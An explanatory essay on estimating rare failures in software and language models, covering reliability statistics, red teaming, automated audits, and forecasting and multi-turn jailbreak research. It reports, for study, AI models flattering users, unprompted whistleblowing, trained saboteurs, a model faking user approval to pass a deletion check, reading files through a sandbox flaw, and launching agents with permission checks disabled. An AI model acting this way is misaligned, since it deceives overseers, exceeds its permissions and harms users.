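After running 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours, a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and about a 10% chance of surviving a year. The tester would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the program even odds of surviving another billion. A tester who starts with good reasons to trust the program can claim more, but nearly all the confidence in a billion-hour claim has to come from those reasons.

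Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. In their example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate. They assumed that the chance of failure for each input is constant. If it changes with running time, testers must measure it separately at each point of interest, which takes even longer.

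Repairing faults as they are found doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent faults appear first and each later repair improves reliability less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

These arguments apply to extreme requirements, and ordinary testing can support more modest claims. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their basic message but rejected the idea that they had set one numerical limit for all software. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the statistics were less of an obstacle. More of the remaining doubt was about whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program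 that checked the answers was correct.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

A language model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, don't change as people chat with it, but the conversation history does. Opening a new session clears that history, much as rebooting the Patriot cleared its clock error. The shop's thirty sessions of six turns therefore have the same weakness as a thousand 90-minute Patriot tests. The relevant age of a conversation is its number of turns or amount of text, however, so leaving it open overnight doesn't make it older.

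Starting again works less well for an agent that stores notes between conversations, because wiping its memory would remove useful facts along with the clutter. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested ten such memory systems over 50 conversations, without changing the weights. With GPT-4o mini, a system that kept rewriting a summary had lost 88% of the test facts by the end. Another system stored the original text and lost nothing, but its accuracy on those facts fell by 37 percentage points between the eighth conversation and the fiftieth, as similar entries crowded out the right ones. It rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a wrong value, probably in part because it was told to reply with just a value. Such fluent wrong answers give engineers no warning like the visible growth in a server's memory use.

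The randomness of a language model's output weakens the comparison further. The Patriot's clock was wrong by the same amount after every 100-hour run, so one long test could have exposed the fault. Butler and Finelli attribute the randomness of software failures to the inputs that happen to arrive, since an ordinary program in a given state either handles a given input correctly or doesn't. A language model's replies also depend on chance, so one long session without a failure is weak evidence that the model is free of such faults, and testers need to repeat long sessions as well as short ones.

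Users also adapt to the system they are using, which Scud missiles did not. Reliability estimates depend on test inputs that resemble real use, and Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability in one setting does not predict its reliability in another. A customer who gets an unhelpful reply rephrases the question, so the model's behaviour affects the inputs it receives next. An attacker deliberately looks for inputs that cause failures. Ordinary customers might trigger a particular fault by chance once in 5,000 years, but someone who has learned how to trigger it can do so every day and tell others how.

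## What short exploratory sessions find in language models

Many failures of language models appear within a few turns of ordinary conversation, without a skilled attacker. A person who knows how the model should behave can recognise them without a written test, much as the professional testers in Itkonen's study did with ordinary software. Noticing a failure doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

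### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considers this a safety problem, especially now that many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

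OpenAI had run offline evaluations of the update, using sets of test prompts without real users. These covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product in real use, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. In-house experts also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

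None of the experts explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's launch process did not measure sycophancy either, so the company had to weigh good test results against a few people's concerns. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, early use and feedback had made the sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

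Adding more users to the A/B test would probably not have helped. People often like replies that agree with them, so sycophancy can raise a model's ratings. Ratings may even have helped cause the problem, since the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down as a training signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy a flattering answer but be worse off after a month of them, and a rating of one reply can't measure that.

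The case is good evidence that people can notice a fault that nobody has written a test for. It is weaker evidence for short sessions, because the experts spent "significant time" with each model and OpenAI doesn't say how many hours that was. The company also doesn't say how often its experts felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If they had complained about all five major updates it had made to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year, their warning would have been of little use.

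A vague warning is also hard to act on. A charter like those Jonathan Bach's team used, such as "look for cases where the model agrees with a user who is wrong", might have turned the unease into concrete examples within an afternoon. OpenAI said afterwards that it would give interactive testing more weight, add evaluations for sycophancy, and block launches over such concerns even when the measurements looked good.

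### Simple probing at Microsoft

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes hands-on testing by Microsoft's red team in more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. The team found that simple techniques often worked as well as methods that calculate an attack from the model's internal numbers, and sometimes better. Those methods need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. In one operation, the team tried a variety of approaches on a model that accepts text and images, and found that its safeguards were much weaker for images.

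Many of the failures involved no attacker. The team also plays ordinary users, such as someone in distress who asks a chatbot for advice. It considers harmful content probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when someone gets it by deliberately breaking the safeguards.

To check an image generator for gender bias, testers asked it for pictures of people in everyday roles, such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying their gender. A person can think of such a prompt in a minute or two, but a single picture can't establish a bias, so the testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

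Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast this work with benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for comparing models. Benchmarks measure kinds of harm that are already defined, while a person exploring can find new ones. People also still have to judge the replies. Other models can grade simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but they are less reliable in fields such as medicine, where the team asks specialists.

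A short session can prove that a failure exists without giving much idea of how common it is. After seeing a single harmful reply, the tester may not know how likely the same prompt is to produce it again, why it happened, or which other prompts would have the same effect. Security flaws in ordinary software are usually easier to reproduce and explain.

The Microsoft paper is a team's account of its own experience. It doesn't compare the hours or success rates of different methods, so it can't show what the simple methods missed. According to the paper, most models at the time took little effort to jailbreak, and simple probing may find less in a model with stronger safeguards.

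### Tests of a single exchange

The shortest possible session is one turn. Developers use such tests heavily because they are cheap to repeat, although they are not exploratory when someone has written the prompts in advance. A recent example is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the tests that the company ran before releasing the model in September 2026. (The company announced a successor in November, in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

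Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted a reply as harmless if it did not help with the requested harm. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model), 94.67% of replies were harmless. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, a system prompt with safety instructions raised this to 99.53%. Neither figure reflects the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in actual use, such as real-time monitoring.

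The system prompt reduced the share of harmful replies from 5.33% to 0.47%. A tester who tried 30 of these requests at random would have about an 81% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply without the system prompt, and about a 13% chance with it. A short session would therefore probably miss the weakness when the system prompt is in use.

Many of the failures were partial, with the model refusing the explicit request but then giving related practical detail. Anthropic grades these replies strictly to see more kinds of failure, and it marked some down even though they discouraged drug use.

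These percentages measure replies to a complete request in an otherwise empty conversation. They don't measure whether the model would refuse the same request after a long exchange. In multi-turn tests, Anthropic found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The percentages also don't cover the shop's assistant, which would have its own system prompt and mostly get questions about parcels.

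### How an automated audit works

An automated audit is closer to exploratory testing. One model improvises conversations or scenarios to probe another, and a model grades the transcripts. Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for these audits, in October 2025 and has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for testing AI.

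A person first describes a situation to explore in a short text called a seed instruction. One of the seeds in *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' current documentation for the tool, is about sycophancy towards someone in a manic episode. A model called the auditor fills in the details, including the user and the system prompt. It then exchanges messages with the target, the model under test, and bases each new message on the target's last reply.

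If the scenario needs tools, the auditor can invent those too. To test the shop's assistant, it could describe an order database, then write a plausible record when the assistant looks up a parcel. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try a different message from an earlier point. By default, the audit runs for at most 30 turns.

A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy. It also gives a written reason that cites particular messages. People can use the scores to choose which transcripts to read. Running all 170-plus built-in seeds typically takes a few hours.

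In an exploratory pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Some models, acting as agents inside invented companies, tried to report wrongdoing without anyone asking them to. A few even tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. A more controlled test, in which the researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time, helped explain this strange behaviour. The models' decisions depended heavily on how much freedom their instructions gave them and on whether the company's leaders were involved.

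### The audit of Claude Fable 5.1

The September 2026 card reports a much larger audit, which Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. The audit consisted of about 4,100 investigations based on about 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten. Some involved attempted misuse and others routine work for simulated users. An investigation could include dozens of separate conversations because the investigating model could rewind or start again. In some investigations, the target model also had real tools on isolated computers.

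The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since their absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios. Overall, Anthropic found slightly more misaligned behaviour (a broad category of harmful or unwanted conduct) in Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was more likely to accept claims of permission that it couldn't check. It was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, or to misreport what a user had said or what a file contained.

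The card also lists seven potential blind spots. The last column of the table is an inference from how the audit works.

| Blind spot | What the audit may miss | Could more short sessions help? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Simulated scenarios may not unfold as real ones would. Anthropic uses real internal sessions as starting points only sparingly, partly to avoid overfitting to one situation. | Not by themselves |
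| Sandbox realism | Flaws in the imitation computer systems can reveal the test and change the model's behaviour. | No |
| Very long trajectories | Misaligned actions may need many turns of persuasion, and summarising a long history can change behaviour further. Coverage is limited. | No |
| Several agents | The investigating model plays the other agents, which may not reproduce how real ones interact. | No |
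| Language | Most investigations are in English, so failures that are more common in other languages count for too little. | Yes, in those languages |
| After a jailbreak | The audit mostly uses jailbreaks to study misuse by people, and does not look for subtler changes in the model's conduct afterwards. | Yes, with new scenarios |
| Impossible tasks | A model may look for a way out of its sandbox when it can't otherwise complete a task. The audit covers only some such cases. | Yes, with new scenarios |

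There is some evidence on how much realism matters. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's analysis of its models' internal activity during audits. The analysis linked a concrete choice to the model's treating the situation as a test in 35% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% of those for its successor, Mythos 5.2. Cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look better or worse than it is.

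### Two hours with the transcripts

An audit also fails if nobody notices the evidence it produces. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three models to openly sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They then ran an automated audit on these three and two harmless models, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

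The researcher classified all five models correctly. The audit's overall summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. For the other two, summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall summaries left it out and the averages barely moved. Averages easily hide this kind of evidence. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.1. The researcher found these two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

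This test was easy in some ways, because the saboteurs did not try to hide and the researcher already did this job in Anthropic's real audits. It was unusually hard in another way, because the harmless models also behaved erratically. Treutlein and colleagues say that the automated scores would have been enough if those models had behaved as well as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even so, the result suggests that a good use of a tester's 90 minutes is to explore transcripts of automated conversations.

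### Whether automation can replace a long campaign

A person can hold only a few conversations a day, which is one of the main weaknesses of exploratory testing, and automation removes it. If each of the 4,100 investigations took one 90-minute block, a tester doing two blocks a day, as Bach's team managed, would need about eight years to finish them. An automated audit is clearly better for finding a failure that shows up in one short conversation in a thousand.

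The auditing tool Petri limits conversations to 30 turns unless the user raises the limit, and long audits get expensive quickly. Each turn's input includes all the earlier turns, so the total input over *T* turns of equal length is proportional to *T*(*T* + 1)/2. That gives 465 units for 30 turns and 45,150 for 300, about 97 times as much, though developers often pay a reduced rate for text that the system has already processed. Rewinding a conversation gives the auditor more attempts but doesn't give the target a longer history.

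The auditor learns during an investigation, because it can see which messages worked and change its approach. But Petri runs its seeds in parallel, so lessons from one don't automatically reach the others. People mostly carry those lessons forward by reading transcripts and writing better seeds. They can also give the auditor reference material and written testing advice, and Anthropic bases some scenarios on real sessions that went wrong. An audit that a team runs and revises for weeks is part of a sustained campaign, but a single overnight run is closer to thousands of hour-long sessions, each by a different newcomer.

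Those newcomers are also much more alike than a group of human testers. In the September audit, Mythos 5 and a variant of it conducted the investigations, and Mythos 5 also graded them. A behaviour that Mythos 5 wrongly doesn't classify as a fault could therefore go unreported in all 4,100 investigations. Judge models also score mainly the behaviours named in their instructions. Petri now scores sycophancy, so it could check every future update for the GPT-4o problem. But OpenAI's experts felt that something was wrong before the company's launch process included any such measure.

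Anthropic says that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well, and regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. For instance, while monitoring internal traffic, the company found that the model had invented a quotation from a user to pass a check that required the user's approval for a deletion. The model worked around restrictions like this to finish a task in fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored replies.

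## Rare failures and the number of attempts needed to see them

Most testers won't see a failure that occurs in one reply out of 10,000, which is about the upper limit of what Anthropic's monitoring found. A service that handles a million requests a day would still produce about 100 such failures daily.

### How many tries it takes

If *n* independent tries each have chance *p* of showing a failure, the chance of seeing it at least once is, as before,

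1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the probability *p* of a failure on each try is one in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 300 tries is 1 − 0.9999^300, or about 3%. To raise that chance to 95%, the tester needs enough tries, *n*, to bring the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − *p*)^*n*, down to 0.05. This gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is very close to 3/*p* when *p* is small, so the tester needs about 30,000 tries.

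| Failure rate | Tries for a 50% chance of seeing it | Tries for 95% | Tries for 99% | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 690,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 1 |

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 attempts on average, a batch of 10,000 attempts has only a 63% chance of including at least one, because some batches include two or three failures and others include none.

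Programs can run 30,000 short sessions fairly cheaply, but someone then has to find the failures, of which there may be about three. If a judge model wrongly flags 1% of the good replies, it raises about 300 false alarms, so a person has to read about a hundred flagged transcripts for each real failure. If the judge misses half the real failures, the tester needs twice as many sessions for the same chance of catching one.

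### What a clean record shows

A tester who has seen no failures can use the same formula to estimate how high *p* might still be. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* that would give no failures in *n* attempts only 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The solution, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is close to 3/*n* when *n* is above about 30, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in keyhole operations.

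The shop's tester found no broken policies in thirty sessions. The rule gives an upper limit of 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%), or as many as about 150,000 bad conversations a year. Three hundred clean sessions would lower the limit to 1%, or about 15,000 a year. The shop would need 30,000 clean sessions to rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence.

This upper limit is not an estimate of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use it as one to be conservative may make worse decisions later. Suppose the shop has tested refunds 30 times without a failure and address changes 3,000 times with six failures. A manager who treats the 10% upper limit for refunds as a failure rate, and compares it with the observed 0.2% for address changes, will spend the whole repair budget on refunds, even though none failed in testing.

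The paper recommends combining the test result with what people already know. That takes judgement, because even supposedly neutral starting assumptions lead to different estimates. If the shop treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before testing, thirty clean sessions give an average estimate of 3.1%. Another standard starting assumption gives 1.6%.

### Why an average rate can mislead

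So far *p* has been a single number, but a model's failure rate varies greatly from one input to another. Two assistants could each fail in one conversation in 10,000, one at random, whatever the customer asks, and the other whenever somebody asks about returning a gift bought with a voucher, which one customer in 10,000 does.

A tester who draws fresh requests at random from real use needs about 30,000 tries to be 95% sure of seeing either failure. But a tester who repeats a few dozen typical requests a thousand times each will probably see the random failure and miss the voucher one.

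Anthropic's published tests of its models against prompt injection show how uneven the rates can be. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. An automated attacker made 200 attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.3% of all attempts succeeded. If every scenario had the same rate, about 18 of the 40 would have had at least one success, but only seven did.

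Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much the risk differs between prompts. They gave five fairly small open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Qwen2.5-7B also gave harmful replies to 1.6% of requests when it chose the most probable token, but the share rose to only 63.9% with 10,000 random replies. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

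The chance of a harmful reply also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. For one request to a model called Phi-4, the riskiest rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. Someone who tries a single wording thousands of times can therefore estimate its risk precisely and still know almost nothing about the risk when the next customer words the request differently.

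### Estimating what testers have not yet seen

A team that has found 40 kinds of failure would like to know how many it has missed. Ecologists have the same problem with rainforest insects, because most species are rare and no survey catches them all. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, which tests software by automatically generating huge numbers of partly random inputs to see what breaks. The paper treats each input as a captured animal and each distinct behaviour as a species. In its main example, a species is a path through the tested program's code, together with whether the program crashed.

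The estimate depends on the singletons, the species that have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input shows something new is the number of singletons divided by the number of inputs. To see why, suppose that species *i* has chance *p*ᵢ of appearing on each input. It appears exactly once in *n* inputs with chance *n* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1). Adding this up over all the species gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by *n* leaves

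Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1)

Each term is the chance that the first *n* − 1 inputs all miss a particular species and the *n*th shows it, so the sum is the chance that the *n*th input shows a new species.

Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 447 singletons (paths that exactly one input had taken), which puts the chance that the next input takes a new path at about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had 95 singletons, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

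The fuzzer had caused no crashes by then. A crash would count as a new species, so Böhme uses the same figure as an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. For crashes alone, the rule of three would give a much lower limit, about 2.4 in 100 million, if the inputs were independent. The Good–Turing estimate has the advantage of also covering behaviour nobody had thought to look for.

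A team could apply this to conversations. If 3,000 sessions with the shop's assistant show 40 kinds of failure, 12 of them only once, then about 0.4% of future conversations (12 in 3,000), or about 6,000 a year, will contain a kind of failure that the team hasn't seen. Counting is the hard part, because a person or a judge model has to decide whether two wrong refunds are the same kind of failure, whereas a fuzzer can automatically detect whether two inputs took the same path. Finer categories also tend to produce more kinds that appear only once. If the team counts only failures and finds none, the estimate is zero, which is far too optimistic, so the rule of three is the better guide.

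The method can also underestimate what remains. After 24 hours, a related formula for the total number of species gives an estimate of roughly 5,200 paths, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

Fuzzers like this one cause a further problem because they build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so the odds change after each discovery. Ten minutes into the run, Böhme extrapolated that the share of program statements covered would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%. A human tester who finds a weakness and follows it up changes the odds in a similar way.

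### The rising cost of each discovery

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used more than four years of processor time on almost 300 programs to measure how the computing needed to find new faults rises. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer could find the same known faults in half the time, but each additional fault found in the same time might require doubling the number of machines again. They simulated the extra machines by speeding up their records of real runs, which leaves out the work of coordinating them, so the computing needed in practice would be higher.

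The formula for the share of defects that a group of testers finds also explains this result. Suppose a program has ten faults that each appear about once in 1,000 inputs, ten that appear once in 10,000 and ten that appear once in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in inputs mostly reveals the next ten faults. Similarly, each doubling of the group testing jEdit added roughly 8 to 14 percentage points to the share of known defects found.

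Böhme and Falk studied fuzzers, automated tools that test a program without relying on an understanding of it. A skilled person who learns how a system works may find the next fault with less effort than the fuzzing results predict, which is one of the main reasons to run a long campaign.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts in a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict failures in large-scale use from small tests that showed no failures. They use the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe on a single try, but its elicitation probability is 0.1%.

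Larger sets of prompts tend to include riskier ones, and Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability often grows predictably with the size of the set. They convert each prompt's elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. They extend this line to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that statisticians use for extremes such as floods.

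If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, the straight line means that

−log *Q*(*n*) = *K* × *n*^(−*c*)

where *K* and *c* come from the fit. In an invented example, one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−4, and one in 1,000 is above 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, which is a factor of 0.75, and the method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase. One prompt in 10,000 should then be above 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, and one in 100,000 above 10^−1.69, or 2%. Anyone who had tried the 1,000 test prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no failure at all.

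To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for information about making it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two then-current Claude models and their base models.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers went from 900 prompts to 90,000. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten.

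But some forecasts were badly wrong. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the ones outside a factor of ten were wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of the true probabilities were tiny, so even an error this large could be small in absolute terms. The average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

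Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one specific sentence, which the researchers could calculate from its token probabilities. A real harmful reply, however, can take many forms. In a smaller experiment, they drew at least 100 replies to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time.

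Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to divide a testing budget. An automated attacker could generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. Choosing by forecast gave the right model in 63% of 223 cases, only a little better than the 54% from always choosing the model that was more often right. Accuracy was higher when the choice mattered more, reaching 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

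### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Measuring a small elicitation probability normally takes thousands of replies to the same prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with a technique called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity while it runs, so that it gives harmful replies more often, and collect replies from this unsafe version. They then correct for the change by giving each harmful reply a weight, according to how likely the original model was to write it:

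estimate = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *P*_original(*x*) / *P*_unsafe(*x*)

Here *k* is the number of replies, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if a judge model classes reply *x* as harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is 100 / (500 × 2,000), or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

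In the experiments, estimates from 1,000 weighted replies per request mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, and overall it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful replies in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it can't confirm the method's estimates of one in a million.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst risk among prompts they had not measured. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the results for the other 70%, with good accuracy. This is a much easier test than the hundredfold extrapolation by Jones and colleagues. The split was also random, so rewordings of the same question probably ended up in both parts.

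Altering a model's internal activity requires access to its weights, so the shop could not use this method on a commercial model it rents. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents an alternative for testers without that access. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, so they don't need an unsafe version. As the model writes, they shift the budget towards unfinished replies that seem likely to end in the failure.

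### Rare events in the tests of Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 describes a failure that appeared in one of thousands of trials. An outside partner had given the model tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In that one trial, the model used a flaw in the sandbox to read files it should not have been able to access. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, partly because the model didn't try to hide its actions and changed nothing outside the test. The partner has since fixed the flaw.

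A single event is weak evidence of how often the failure occurs. If "thousands" means 3,000, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 540 to one in 120,000. The partner also searched for earlier cases and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing in the same test. Apparently nobody had noticed at the time, so a batch of trials with no reported failures may still contain some.

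While monitoring its internal traffic, Anthropic found workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of replies. In fewer than 0.001%, the model wrote scripts to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. Odd but mostly harmless behaviour, such as reporting praise from a user whose name the model had made up, was about equally rare. These percentages include only what the automated monitor recognised, so the true rates may be higher.

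Anthropic's automated audit, with about 4,100 investigations, is small by comparison. If a behaviour appeared independently in one investigation in 10,000, the audit would have about a 34% chance of including it at least once. At one in 100,000, the chance would be 4%. Measuring the rate takes far more investigations, because the uncertainty in a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count. An estimate accurate to about 20% needs 25 sightings, which would take 250,000 investigations at a rate of one in 10,000.

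This arithmetic helps explain Anthropic's remark that no feasible number of investigations could characterise some behaviours well. Anthropic was responding to Claude Mythos 5, which had reviewed the draft report and pointed out its thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Investigators can improve an audit's chance of finding a behaviour by setting up situations that make it more likely, but the audit then no longer measures how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

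### When extrapolation fails

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and prompts in real use come from the same distribution, and they did not test what happens when the distributions differ. If the shop samples its customers' requests in June, it will collect few questions about Christmas presents, and a forecast from those requests may be badly wrong in December. Jones and colleagues suggest continuous monitoring, which the shop could do by regularly repeating the forecast with recent conversations.

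Attackers deliberately change the distribution of prompts. The simulated attackers in these experiments wrote their prompts without seeing how the model had answered earlier ones. A real attacker can learn from each refusal, so a thousand failed attempts may make the next one more likely to succeed, even though under the rule of three they would count as evidence that success is rare.

A forecast can also fail when customers behave as before, if the sample contains none of the dangerous inputs. Suppose one request in 100,000 belongs to a type that always makes the assistant fail. A test with 1,000 random requests has only a 1% chance of including one. If it includes none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary requests, and the line through them doesn't account for the other type. A service with a million requests a day would fail about ten times a day, even though the forecast may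 look reassuring. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

Testers can instead search deliberately for prompts that cause a failure, which makes them less dependent on a lucky sample. Jones and colleagues point out that testers may then find failures too rare ever to occur in real use, and may miss failures that do occur because they searched among the wrong prompts.

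Both teams tested single prompts, so their results don't cover failures that need a long conversation history. Angell and colleagues suggest covering these by adding a simulated user who answers the model, then multiplying the weights across all the turns. They have not yet tried this, and it may be difficult in long conversations because multiplying many weights can leave a handful of conversations with almost all of the total weight.

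## Manipulation spread over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker usually starts with harmless messages and moves in small steps towards a request the model would refuse if asked outright, adapting each message to the model's last reply. A customer who wants a refund that the shop's policy forbids might do much the same without thinking of it as an attack.

Researchers often find that attacks spread over several turns succeed more often than single messages. One explanation is that a long conversation weakens the model's resistance. Another is that ten messages give the attacker ten chances. A tester on a budget needs to know which explanation is right, because if it is the second, many short sessions could provide the extra chances more cheaply.

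The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a grader counts as successful. It means little unless the researchers say how many tries and turns the attacker had.

### Long conversations and extra chances

In *AutoAdv*, Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025) used one model to attack others with a standard set of harmful requests. The attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with up to five. They concluded that extended interactions seem to weaken a model's defences. They also cite earlier human testing, reported in a 2024 paper by Nathaniel Li and colleagues, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, as evidence that some weaknesses appear only over several turns.

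But AutoAdv sends another message only when the last one has failed, so the number of turns and the number of tries rise together. If every message had an independent 35% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is 1 − 0.65^5, or 88%, slightly more than AutoAdv achieved. Requests differ in difficulty, though, which makes retries less useful. At the extreme, if 35% of the requests always worked and the rest never did, five tries would still give 35%. Independent retries could explain anywhere from none to all of AutoAdv's gain. Five separate single-turn attempts at each request would have helped to show how much.

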